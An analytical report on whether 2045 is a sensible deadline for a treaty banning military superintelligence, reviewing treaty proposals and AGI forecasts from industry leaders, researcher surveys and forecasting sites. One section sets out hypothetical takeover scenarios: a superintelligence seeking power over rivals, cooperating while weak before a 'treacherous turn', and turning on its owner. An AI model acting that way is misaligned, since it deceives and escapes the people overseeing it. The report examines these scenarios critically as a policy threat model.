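# Is 2045 a Justified Deadline for a Treaty on Military Superintelligence? What AGI Forecasts Can and Cannot Support

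## What would a treaty on military superintelligence do, and where does the date 2045 come from?

A treaty on military superintelligence would be an agreement in which states promise not to build, or not to use in war, AI that far exceeds human ability. No such treaty exists. So far, diplomats have discussed military AI in general. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General published a first report on AI in the military domain, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin's chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that participants at talks in Geneva considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge. Most of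 that discussion dealt with conventional military operations, and some with nuclear command.

A more ambitious idea is for states to conclude a treaty on military superintelligence by 2045. Whether that date makes sense depends on when the technology arrives and which event the treaty has to precede.

### AGI, superintelligence and the odds of a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some forecasters use much more demanding definitions than others, so a forecast of AGI means little without its definition. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all intellectual tasks. The period between the two is called takeoff, and estimates of its length vary enormously.

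Military superintelligence is a superintelligence that a state builds for military use or later turns to military use. The second case matters because a company could build such a system for drug research or office work, and a defence ministry could then take it over.

Nobody knows when any of this will arrive, so a careful forecaster gives a probability for each year instead of a single date. Adding the yearly figures up gives the cumulative probability, which is the chance that the thing has arrived by the end of a given year. The median date is the year in which that running total reaches 50%. Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, give these (made-up) answers about superintelligence:

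| Arrival by the end of | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% | 1% |
| 2035 | 35% | 10% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |
| 2045 | 60% | 90% |
| 2060 | 75% | 99% |

The median of a forecast isn't enough to judge whether a treaty date is safe. Ann and Ben both have a median date of 2040, but a treaty that starts to work at the end of 2035 has a 35% chance of being too late if Ann is right, and a 10% chance if Ben is. If it starts to work at the end of 2045 instead, the chance is 60% for Ann and 90% for Ben. Ann's figures stay well below 100% because she thinks superintelligence may take a century, or never come.

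### The closest existing proposal

The closest thing to a worked-out plan is *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022). One author works at George Washington University and the other at the Center for Global Nonkilling, a peace organisation in Honolulu. They start from a world where states still fight and several already build AI into their forces, and describe two ways a superintelligence could end up at war.

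One route is what the article calls ASI-enabled warfare, in which a state uses artificial superintelligence (ASI) to fight for global domination. Whoever builds ASI first could lock in an economic or military lead by preventing anyone else from building a rival system. Competitors can see that coming, so they hurry and cut corners on safety. They may also consider striking first, and the article treats a nuclear attack on a rival's unfinished project as a real possibility. All of this could happen even if the system does exactly what its owners ask.

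In ASI-directed warfare, the system fights for itself. Carayannis and Draper borrow a 2018 argument by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger that almost any long-term or planet-wide goal is easier to reach when no rival can interfere, so acquiring the means to beat rivals becomes a sub-goal. This applies even to a benevolent system, which could not protect everyone on Earth from hostile AIs without the power to reach everyone. A system with this sub-goal might cooperate while it is weak and stop once it is strong, a change known as the treacherous turn.

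The article also describes how a state's weapon could become a threat to the state. Engineers build a system with broadly altruistic goals, and politicians then demand changes that make it serve one nation. Hasty changes leave its goals inconsistent, increase its distrust of its programmers and make it more prone to military options, until it turns on its owner. The steps are plausible, but no experiment supports them, and they depend on assumptions about how a superintelligence would keep its goals consistent. A treaty negotiator can ignore most of this argument and keep the simpler point that a political decision can turn a civilian project into a military one, possibly late in the project and at short notice.

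The remedy is a peace treaty and a companion convention. The Universal Global Peace Treaty is mostly about war in general rather than AI. States would commit not to declare or engage in interstate war, and the treaty specifically mentions nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber war, including war enhanced by AI or ASI. Complaints about breaches would go to the United Nations. An optional protocol would commit states to settle civil wars through arbitration by a peace commission. The treaty would also track deaths in armed conflict, which are supposed to fall step by step.

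As with most treaties, states would first sign, which is largely symbolic, and then ratify, which is the practical commitment. Carayannis and Draper suggest that the treaty should enter into force, or begin to bind the states that ratified it, once 40 UN members have ratified. They take that number from the convention banning anti-personnel mines.

An earlier draft of the treaty, in Draper's *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (2020), was looser. It offered states five optional protocols and required them to accept at least one. Draper conceded that the main body was largely symbolic and unenforceable. By 2022 the ban on interstate war had moved into the main body.

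The companion text, a Cyberweapons and AI Convention, is the part that deals directly with military superintelligence. It has 15 articles, like the Biological Weapons Convention, and borrows that treaty's language. Parties would promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" cyberweapons or "AGI or artificial superintelligence weapons".

That wording covers AGI weapons as well as superintelligence weapons, so the convention would have to be in place before AGI arrives, however long the step from AGI to superintelligence takes. The article also defines AGI as human-level or above-human AI, which makes superintelligence a special case of AGI.

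The clause also covers only "weapons", not the underlying system. A laboratory could build a superintelligence for civilian purposes without breaching it. The breach would come only when a government put the system to military use, which would leave the other parties very little time to notice. Biological weapons raise a similar problem, since the same microbes serve vaccine research, but a government could convert a superintelligence to military use much faster, by giving it a different instruction. Closing the gap would require restricting the systems themselves, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to do by banning all superintelligence, military or not.

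An older proposal restricts the kind of system instead of its use. In 2018 Anand Ramamoorthy and Roman Yampolskiy recommended a UN-sponsored "Benevolent AGI Treaty", to be ratified by member states, that would allow only altruistic superintelligence. This would cover civilian laboratories too. But inspectors would need a way to tell whether a system is altruistic, and a system that behaves well only while it is weak would pass any behavioural test given at that stage.

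### Would anyone keep it?

Carayannis and Draper use a historical study by Giovanni Mantilla to explain why a powerful state might accept such limits. Mantilla searched British and American archives to find out why the two countries joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and found that they acted partly from self-interest but also had a good deal of concern about world opinion and about looking like civilised states. Mantilla calls this mixture of motives conforming instrumentalism. Carayannis and Draper infer that major powers might join a peace treaty for the same reasons, and that a state which sponsored it early would gain prestige.

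The Geneva Conventions are a weaker precedent for a ban on military superintelligence than they seem. They govern how states treat prisoners, the wounded and civilians, and did not require Britain or the United States to give up a weapon that might decide the next war, as a ban would. According to the article, Mantilla found that hard-headed calculation did dominate where particular provisions were especially challenging, and a superintelligence ban would be challenging in its entirety.

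The treaty is also meant to influence the superintelligence itself. Carayannis and Draper hope that a widely ratified treaty would show the system that peace is part of what humanity, on reflection, wants, which might make it hesitate if ordered to attack. They also suggest research into letting a young superintelligence sign the treaty. They admit that there is probably little hope if the system sees the world purely in terms of power, yet they conclude that the treaty is likely the only social measure that could sway its calculations. The article does not support so strong a claim. A treaty would not sway a system that gives no weight to human norms, and a system that does give them weight could learn from many other sources that people prefer peace.

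Still, this part of the argument implies that the treaty must be in place before ASI, though it doesn't set a year. A treaty can influence a superintelligence only if the treaty exists first, and a government that already has a decisive weapon has much less reason to negotiate it away.

Under the 40-ratification rule, forty states with no advanced AI industry could bring the treaty into force among themselves while every country able to build a superintelligence stayed outside. Carayannis and Draper accept this, and argue that a treaty without the major powers would still send a signal. But it would do almost nothing to restrain countries from building the weapon.

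### Where could 2045 come from?

The body of the 2022 article sets no deadline. The only time window in the proposal's history comes from an earlier plan, in which Draper wanted to use a breakthrough in fusion energy, expected between about 2025 and 2035, to launch the peace treaty. The model was the Baruch Plan, a failed US proposal from 1946 to put atomic energy under UN control. The 2022 article dropped the fusion argument and did not replace its dates.

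No other known text names 2045 as the deadline for a treaty on military superintelligence. The date therefore has no known author and no stated reasons to check, so the proposal has to be judged on its merits. Any explanation of where the number came from is a guess, but there are several possible sources.

The best-known prediction for 2045 in discussions of AI is Ray Kurzweil's. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor set that year for the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence vastly outstrips all human intelligence and transforms human life. He expected human-level AI by 2029. If the treaty deadline comes from this forecast, it is too late, because a treaty concluded in 2045 would leave no margin before the transformation. On the same forecast, a ban on AGI weapons would come sixteen years after human-level AI.

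The date could also have come from surveys of researchers, since some older ones had median dates near the middle of the century. That would be a milder form of the same mistake, because a treaty that begins to work on the median date has an even chance of being too late.

Another source of the 2045 date is the campaign for nuclear disarmament. That year is the centenary of both the United Nations and the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *2045*, a campaigners' article by Ware, Proskova and Chowdhury (2020), traces the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons by that year to a proposal that Kazakhstan's first president brought to the UN. Hiroshima Prefecture adopted the same target year in 2018 and gave both anniversaries as its reason, according to Kyoren (2018), in *Hiroshima Prefecture to urge U.N. to realize a world without nuclear weapons*. The prefecture still calls for a world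 free of nuclear weapons "by 2045 at the latest" on its page *A-Bombing & Reconstruction*. More than 500 civil society organisations made the same demand in September 2025, in an appeal announced in Nuclear Abolition Day's *World leaders urged to prevent nuclear war, end the nuclear arms race* (2025).

This candidate fits best, if only because it links 2045 to both arms control and the UN. Someone who wanted a superintelligence treaty to accompany nuclear abolition would naturally choose the same anniversary. But an anniversary contains no information about AI. Campaigners choose it because it helps them rally people, which is a good reason when the weapons have existed for eighty years and abolishing them sooner is always better. Timing matters differently for a weapon that doesn't exist yet, because the aim is to agree a treaty before it does. Round dates also get pushed back. Kyoren notes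 that Mayors for Peace, a network of cities led by the mayor of Hiroshima, had been working toward abolition by 2020.

The year has also served as a setting for stories about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* asked teams to imagine a hopeful 2045 and to supply a timeline of events from 2022 onwards. In *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest*, Yelizarova, one of the organisers, explained that the year is easy to picture because most people now living will still be alive. The choice had nothing to do with forecasting. The rules also stipulate that AGI has existed for at least five years by 2045, so in that scenario a treaty concluded that year would come well after AGI.

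The year 2045 could also come from the end of a twenty-year moratorium on superintelligence that began in 2025. But states would have needed an agreement at the start to make the moratorium hold, so the treaty date in that plan would be 2025.

For comparison, the nearby date of 2040 has a known source. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying the development of superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. That date is a target for the technology, not for a treaty. If the delay succeeded and superintelligence were built as soon as it ended, a treaty in 2045 would come five years after the technology it was meant to prevent.

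### Three meanings of "by 2045"

A treaty deadline is the year by which states are to conclude a treaty, but people use the phrase loosely to mean that negotiations have begun by then, that states have signed, or that the treaty is in force. Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons were fairly clear about which they meant. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to negotiate such a treaty by 2026, and Human Rights Watch (2023) describes this as a timeframe for completing negotiations. That timeframe doesn't cover when the rules would become binding. Nuclear disarmament campaigners ask for far more by their date, because they want the weapons eliminated by then.

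Years can separate these stages. After signature, governments have to ratify, and the parties have to set up verification, the means by which they check that the others comply. The lead time is the number of years between signing a treaty and having it in force with working verification. Suppose, purely for illustration, that negotiations take five years and the lead time is four. The same deadline then gives very different results:

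| What has happened by the end of 2045 | When the treaty actually works |
|---|---|
| Negotiations have begun | End of 2054 |
| States have signed | End of 2049 |
| The treaty is in force, with working verification | End of 2045 |

For 2045 to be early enough, a forecast has to give a low cumulative probability of arrival by the date in the right-hand column. How low depends on how much risk people will accept, which no forecast can settle. If someone will tolerate a 10% chance that the treaty comes too late, and reads the deadline as the year of signature, they need a forecast with at most a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2049. Ann's forecast puts 15% of the probability ten or more years before the median, so with a spread like hers, the median would have to be later than 2059.

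The fair test of a 2045 deadline is whether the world would be safe if governments used all the time it allows. States could finish earlier, in 2030 for example, and then the date would do no harm. But a deadline is meant for governments that would otherwise put the work off, and those governments are likely to use most of the time they get.

Which forecast matters also depends on what the treaty bans. If it covers only superintelligence, the relevant forecast is for superintelligence, and a long takeoff would allow some extra years after AGI. If it follows the wording of Carayannis and Draper and bans AGI weapons as well, the relevant forecast is for AGI, and those extra years no longer help. In both cases, the relevant date is the first arrival anywhere, including in countries that never signed.

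## When do the leaders of AI companies expect AGI?

Most leaders of American AI companies expect AGI, or something close to it, by 2030. One senior executive thinks his company has already built it. They aren't all predicting the same thing, so the table below gives each prediction in roughly the speaker's own terms. Where a speaker said how many years away it was, the date column gives the corresponding calendar years.

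| Speaker | When and where | What is predicted | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026, own essay | "Powerful AI", better than any Nobel Prize winner | 2027 to early 2028 | "Could be"; perhaps much later |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026, TIME | OpenAI declares internally that it has AGI | December 2026 | An estimate |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Late 2025, Die Welt | Models that do things people cannot | By 2030 | "Very surprised" otherwise |
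| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026, The Wall Street Journal Magazine | AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | 2028 or 2029 | Expects it |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | December 2025, company podcast | "Minimal AGI", able to do the thinking a typical person can do | By 2028 | 50% |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | September 2026, public comment | AI ahead of humans in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 | No figure |
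| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026, Financial Times | AI does most office work done at a computer | 2027 | Stated flatly |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | July 2024, 36Kr | AGI | 2026 to 2034 | Sure only that it will come in our lifetimes |
| Robin Li, Baidu | May 2024, conference in Paris | AI smarter than humans | After 2034 | No figure |

Legg is the only one who attaches a probability to a date. A forecast that AGI "could" arrive by a certain date is much weaker than it sounds. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. But he also wrote that powerful AI could be "considerably further out", so he wouldn't be wrong if it came in 2040. Semafor reports that he reasons mostly from the current rate of improvement.

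Hassabis and Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, forecast AGI for nearly the same year but use very different standards for it. Legg's minimal AGI has to match an ordinary person. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", which Kanchwala mentions alongside Hassabis's new forecast in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. As Hassabis described the test in early 2026, engineers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Few humans would pass this test, so if Hassabis expects a machine to pass it by 2029, he is much more optimistic than Legg.

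Suleyman avoids the term AGI in his forecast. He told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers within 12 to 18 months. His forecast about office work could come true without AI able to run a laboratory or plan a war.

The two Chinese forecasts are more than two years old, which is a long time in this field. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the real goal, but he gave no year. China would have to join the treaty, but there is no good recent evidence about when the leaders of Chinese laboratories expect AGI.

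### Has AGI already arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He left users to decide whether Astra itself met the definition.

Brockman was vaguer when reporters pressed him. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

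OpenAI does have a usable definition of AGI. According to Futurism, the company has described it as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Testing Astra against that definition would mean comparing it with workers across a large share of the economy. OpenAI instead showed a set of demonstrations. According to Fried, Astra can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city scene and draft a tax return from a wage form, and it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. That range is impressive for one system, but it doesn't show whether Astra is better than people at most paid work.

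OpenAI's leaders gave several answers within a few weeks. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) reports from the TIME interview that Altman expected the company to declare AGI internally by December. ИноСМИ's *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026), a Russian translation of TIME's article, reports that OpenAI considered itself 80% of the way to AGI. Brockman then said he thought the company had reached it.

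Altman had already made a similar claim that year. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later called this a spiritual statement rather than a literal one, according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He added that AGI would still need many medium-sized breakthroughs. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime partner, said he didn't think anyone was close, according to aivoraai's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*. Both men were speaking months before Astra, so their remarks can't establish what Astra is.

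The most telling disagreement comes from Hassabis, who still put AGI two to three years away seven weeks after Astra's release. He runs a rival company and has no wish to credit OpenAI with achieving AGI, but he also uses a stricter definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, objects on different grounds. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, published the day before Astra came out, Marcus (2026) points out that current AI systems still make things up.

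This disagreement would matter in a treaty. Carayannis and Draper propose a convention that bans AGI weapons, which would already be late on Brockman's view but would have two or three years left on Hassabis's. If negotiators did not define AGI, there could be years of argument about whether anyone had broken the ban.

### How the dates have moved

Musk has the worst record of the group. In July 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In July 2025, no available AI was vastly smarter than people in general, though experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had just reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

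He made another prediction in April 2024. Marcus quotes him guessing that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", meaning 2025. Around the end of 2025, METR, which measures how long a task AI can handle, was testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Amodei cites the result in his January essay: the model could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. A skilled person would be expected to succeed more often than that, so the prediction was wrong.

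On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Mehta, in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, reports that three weeks later he extended the claim to all fields and moved the date to 2028. Marcus says that Musk pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. That's a little unfair, since "anything digital" is a more precise claim than the earlier "smarter than any one human". Still, both predictions were for less than two years ahead, about 20 months in 2024 and 16 months in August 2026. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and says he got no reply.

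Musk's longer-range date may have slipped too. In 2024 he thought that the total computing power of AI would exceed that of all humans in five years, or 2029. In July 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reported another five-year forecast, which runs to 2031. If he again meant humanity's combined intelligence, his date slipped by two years in a little over two years.

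Amodei's dates have moved less. In August 2023 he said that within two or three years a model might seem like a well-educated person to someone who talked to it for an hour, which was about right. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) gave 2026 as the earliest date for powerful AI. Fifteen months later he wrote that it could be one to two years away and presented this as what he had said before. But one year from then was 2027, so his earliest date had moved back from 2026 to 2027.

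He also made a narrower, checkable prediction. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By that autumn he reported that this was true at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. The forecast was wrong for the software industry as a whole, which is a mistake one would expect from someone who works at a leading laboratory.

Since then he has sounded more urgent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says AI has been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer of 2026 and could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His 2024 essay gave a similar five to ten years for medical progress, but counted them from the arrival of powerful AI. If he still reasons that way, he now thinks powerful AI is very near, though he may have been writing loosely. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower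 Jacob Coxon agree*, reported that both men thought something terrifying could happen within months.

Altman is hard to score because his concrete forecasts have done well but his grand ones contradict each other. In *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), he expected 2026 to bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". It did, and Astra's contribution on prime numbers is one example. OpenAI also aimed to build an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that Astra met this goal, though that is OpenAI's assessment of its own work. The company's next goal, a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, matters more for a treaty because a machine that does AI research could shorten the takeoff from AGI to superintelligence.

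Altman's statements about when to expect superintelligence are inconsistent. In September 2024 he thought it possible "in a few thousand days" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). If that means two to four thousand days, the date falls between 2030 and 2035. In June 2025 he wrote that the takeoff had started and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. Yet in August 2026 he told TIME that a year earlier he had not thought the world was on a short-term path to it.

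Altman has been just as inconsistent about the singularity. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he said it had arrived. By 6 December he said humanity was only "on the eve" of it, according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). His most useful remark is probably one from the same conversation, that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029.

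Musk's dates for AGI recede as they get close, but Hassabis has brought his forward. In March 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. By October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) also reports this change. Legg's forecast has hardly moved. At the end of 2011, he wrote on his blog that his forecast for human-level AI had a mean of 2028.

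### Reasons to discount them, and reasons not to

The obvious reason to doubt these forecasts is that the leaders making them need to raise money. When Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Futurism noted that this matched the company's pitch to investors, which was that it could deliver valuable AI if they supplied more money and computers. The sums have grown since. Marcus reproduces a post that puts OpenAI's commitments to buy computing power at $750 billion through 2030. A chief executive with commitments that large can't easily tell investors that AGI is twenty years away. Marcus makes the same complaint about Musk, whose forecasts he thinks always err in the direction that raises the share price.

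AI companies can benefit from warning about AGI as well as from promising it. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) discusses Amodei's later call for slower development and notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A leading company has something to gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. A government that believes AGI is two years away will also want advice quickly, most likely from the people building it.

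Short forecasts also help companies hire, since ambitious researchers want to be where the breakthrough happens. But a poll of founders would show short timelines even if they were all sincere, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to found AI companies than people who think it's a century away.

In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha reads Amodei less cynically, as someone unusually close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Sincerity is hard to check from outside, but two cases count against fundraising as the whole explanation. Google pays for DeepMind largely out of its advertising profits, so Hassabis has much less need to excite investors, yet his date is only a year or so later than Musk's. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised billions of dollars for a new company, Safe Superintelligence, while giving a much longer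 forecast than any of his competitors, so investors evidently don't require a forecast of 2028.

The leaders also know things that outsiders don't. Pachocki judged Astra a research intern in August, before the public could try it. When Altman told Axios in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that the models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", he had seen versions that hardly anyone else had. A laboratory's unreleased models may be some months ahead of the ones it sells, which helps its leaders predict the next year or two. But this gives them little extra insight into 2035, when progress will depend on inventions that nobody has made yet.

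The company leaders who make these forecasts also control the spending and decide how large the next training run will be. OpenAI, for example, trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas. Their forecasts are to some extent plans, so a near date is more believable from them than from a bystander. However much a company spends, though, its method may still stop working.

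A government should therefore treat these statements as decent evidence that very capable AI could arrive within a few years, but poor evidence that it will. It should give the least weight to the vaguest statements and the most to goals that an outsider could check, such as an automated researcher by March 2028.

### People who left and expect it later

Two researchers who helped found OpenAI gave longer forecasts in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the autumn of 2025.

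Andrej Karpathy, who also led AI work at Tesla, put AGI about a decade away. He expected AI agents to become useful slowly, because the agents of the time couldn't learn continually on the job and were clumsy at using a computer. He thought these problems were solvable, but that solving them would take around ten years. He knew his forecast was pessimistic by San Francisco standards, though optimistic compared with opinion almost everywhere else.

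Sutskever estimated that it would take five to twenty years to build a system that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman. His main reason was that AI models generalise far worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in a few weeks, while a model needs enormous amounts of data and can still fail at something slightly new. He thought that making models bigger would not fix this and that the field needed new ideas, and it is hard to predict when those will come.

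These forecasts are useful because the two men know the technology and had less reason to promote the big laboratories' plans. Sutskever still has a commercial interest, because his company is looking for a new method and benefits if people think the old one will stall. Both men spoke about a year before Astra, so they hadn't seen the progress of 2026 and may well have shortened their estimates since.

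### How far before 2045?

Eleven people have given a view, counting Brockman, Karpathy and Sutskever, and nine of them name dates entirely before 2045. Brockman thinks AGI came in 2026, 19 years before the deadline. The latest years named by Suleyman, Amodei, Legg, Musk, Hassabis and Altman are 15 to 18 years before it. The gap is 11 years for Liang and about 10 for Karpathy.

The other two are Sutskever, whose range is 2030 to 2045, and Li, who said only that AGI would take more than ten years. Neither rules out AGI before 2045.

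A 2045 deadline would look early only if the nine forecasts were very wrong. For example, AGI would have to take more than eighteen years instead of the three years that Hassabis predicts. Musk's forecasts have missed by a wide margin before, but not yet by that much.

Most of these dates are for AGI, and the speakers usually don't say how much later superintelligence would follow. Statements that AGI "could" arrive by some date also don't let us estimate the chance that a treaty would come too late. Legg's figure does. If he is right, a ban on AGI weapons that starts to work at the end of 2045 has at least an even chance of coming seventeen years late.

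## What dates do researchers, forecasters and models give for AGI and superintelligence?

Company leaders mostly give dates without odds. Researchers, forecasters and modellers usually give both, so their answers allow a rough estimate of the chance that AGI arrives before 2045. The estimates range from about 14% to more than 80%, partly because people disagree about the technology, but much of the spread comes from differences in how the questions were worded.

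### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one of the earliest surveys, run in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people, including participants in AGI conferences and the hundred most-cited authors in the field, and asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent saw an even chance of this by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Many of these people were already interested in AGI, so the sample wasn't neutral.

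Since 2016 Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has led larger surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. Her team set a much higher bar, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team told respondents to consider what machines could do, whether or not employers would use them, and to assume that science continues without serious disruption.

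| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 (lower bar) | 170 | 31% | 2040–2050 |
| Grace's team, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| Grace's team, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| Grace's team, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

Respondents also gave a 10% chance that it would come much sooner, by 2022 in Müller and Bostrom's survey, by 2025 in the 2016 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 one.

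In Grace's surveys, some respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, while others gave the probability of HLMI within a fixed number of years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047. The two ways of asking should give the same result, but people given fixed years made noticeably later forecasts, which suggests that many respondents had no firm view beforehand.

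The forecast date shifted by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years in the about fifteen months before the 2023 survey. Grace's team hadn't changed the definition. The most likely cause is that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers saw machines do things they had expected much later. Their reaction was sensible, but a forecast that can move thirteen years so quickly is a poor basis for choosing a particular year. The 2023 answers are also three years old now.

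In the same survey, Grace's team also asked about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 10% date was 2037 and the even-chance date was 2116, down from 2164 in the survey a year earlier. The even-chance date is 69 years after the one for HLMI, which makes little sense because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

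*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the gap as an effect of framing. It also quotes Müller and Bostrom's milder wording as the definition of HLMI, which makes the gap look more reasonable than it is. A probable explanation is that people asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon or a priest at work may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks".

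The review also warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace's team checked for this and found that most groups replied at similar rates. But they could only compare observable characteristics, and interest in AGI is hard to observe in people who didn't reply.

### Expert panels and forecasting sites

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer figures, from April and May 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting world events. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's founding report, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so they probably thought about their answers more than most survey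 respondents do.

Under the panel's definition, AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists.

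The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, their answers imply an overall chance of AGI of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, not 2050. These overall figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two questions. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047 if it happens.

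These dates are late partly because the definition counts a system only after the panel has had time to notice it and agree about it. A system that a defence ministry kept secret would never count, since nobody could buy it, which is a serious omission for a treaty on military AI. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected to similar wording in an earlier wave, because a forecast of what panelists will say isn't the same as a probability that something will happen. The institute changed its report in response. It has also acknowledged, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that its median expert was probably underestimating progress on a hard programming test.

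Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast, give much earlier dates. The site's main question is when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The system has to pass a difficult Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and assemble a detailed model car from its parts. It also has to average at least 90% on a large set of academic exams, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt.

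The exam requirements are easy by the standards of 2026, but building the model car requires robotics, which the institute's panel leaves out. A system could be dangerous in military planning without being able to build the car.

Early in 2026 the Metaculus community's estimate was August 2032, based on about 1,800 forecasters. *Situational Awareness*, a post that scores a well-known 2024 essay of the same name, gives the February figures as a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. On 4 September, the day after GPT-6 Astra came out, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted a median of February 2033. The date hardly moved over those months, even though AI improved a great deal. Earlier forecasts shifted much more. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the forecast for an easier "weak AGI" question was at one point January 2026, about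 25 years earlier than it had been in early 2020.

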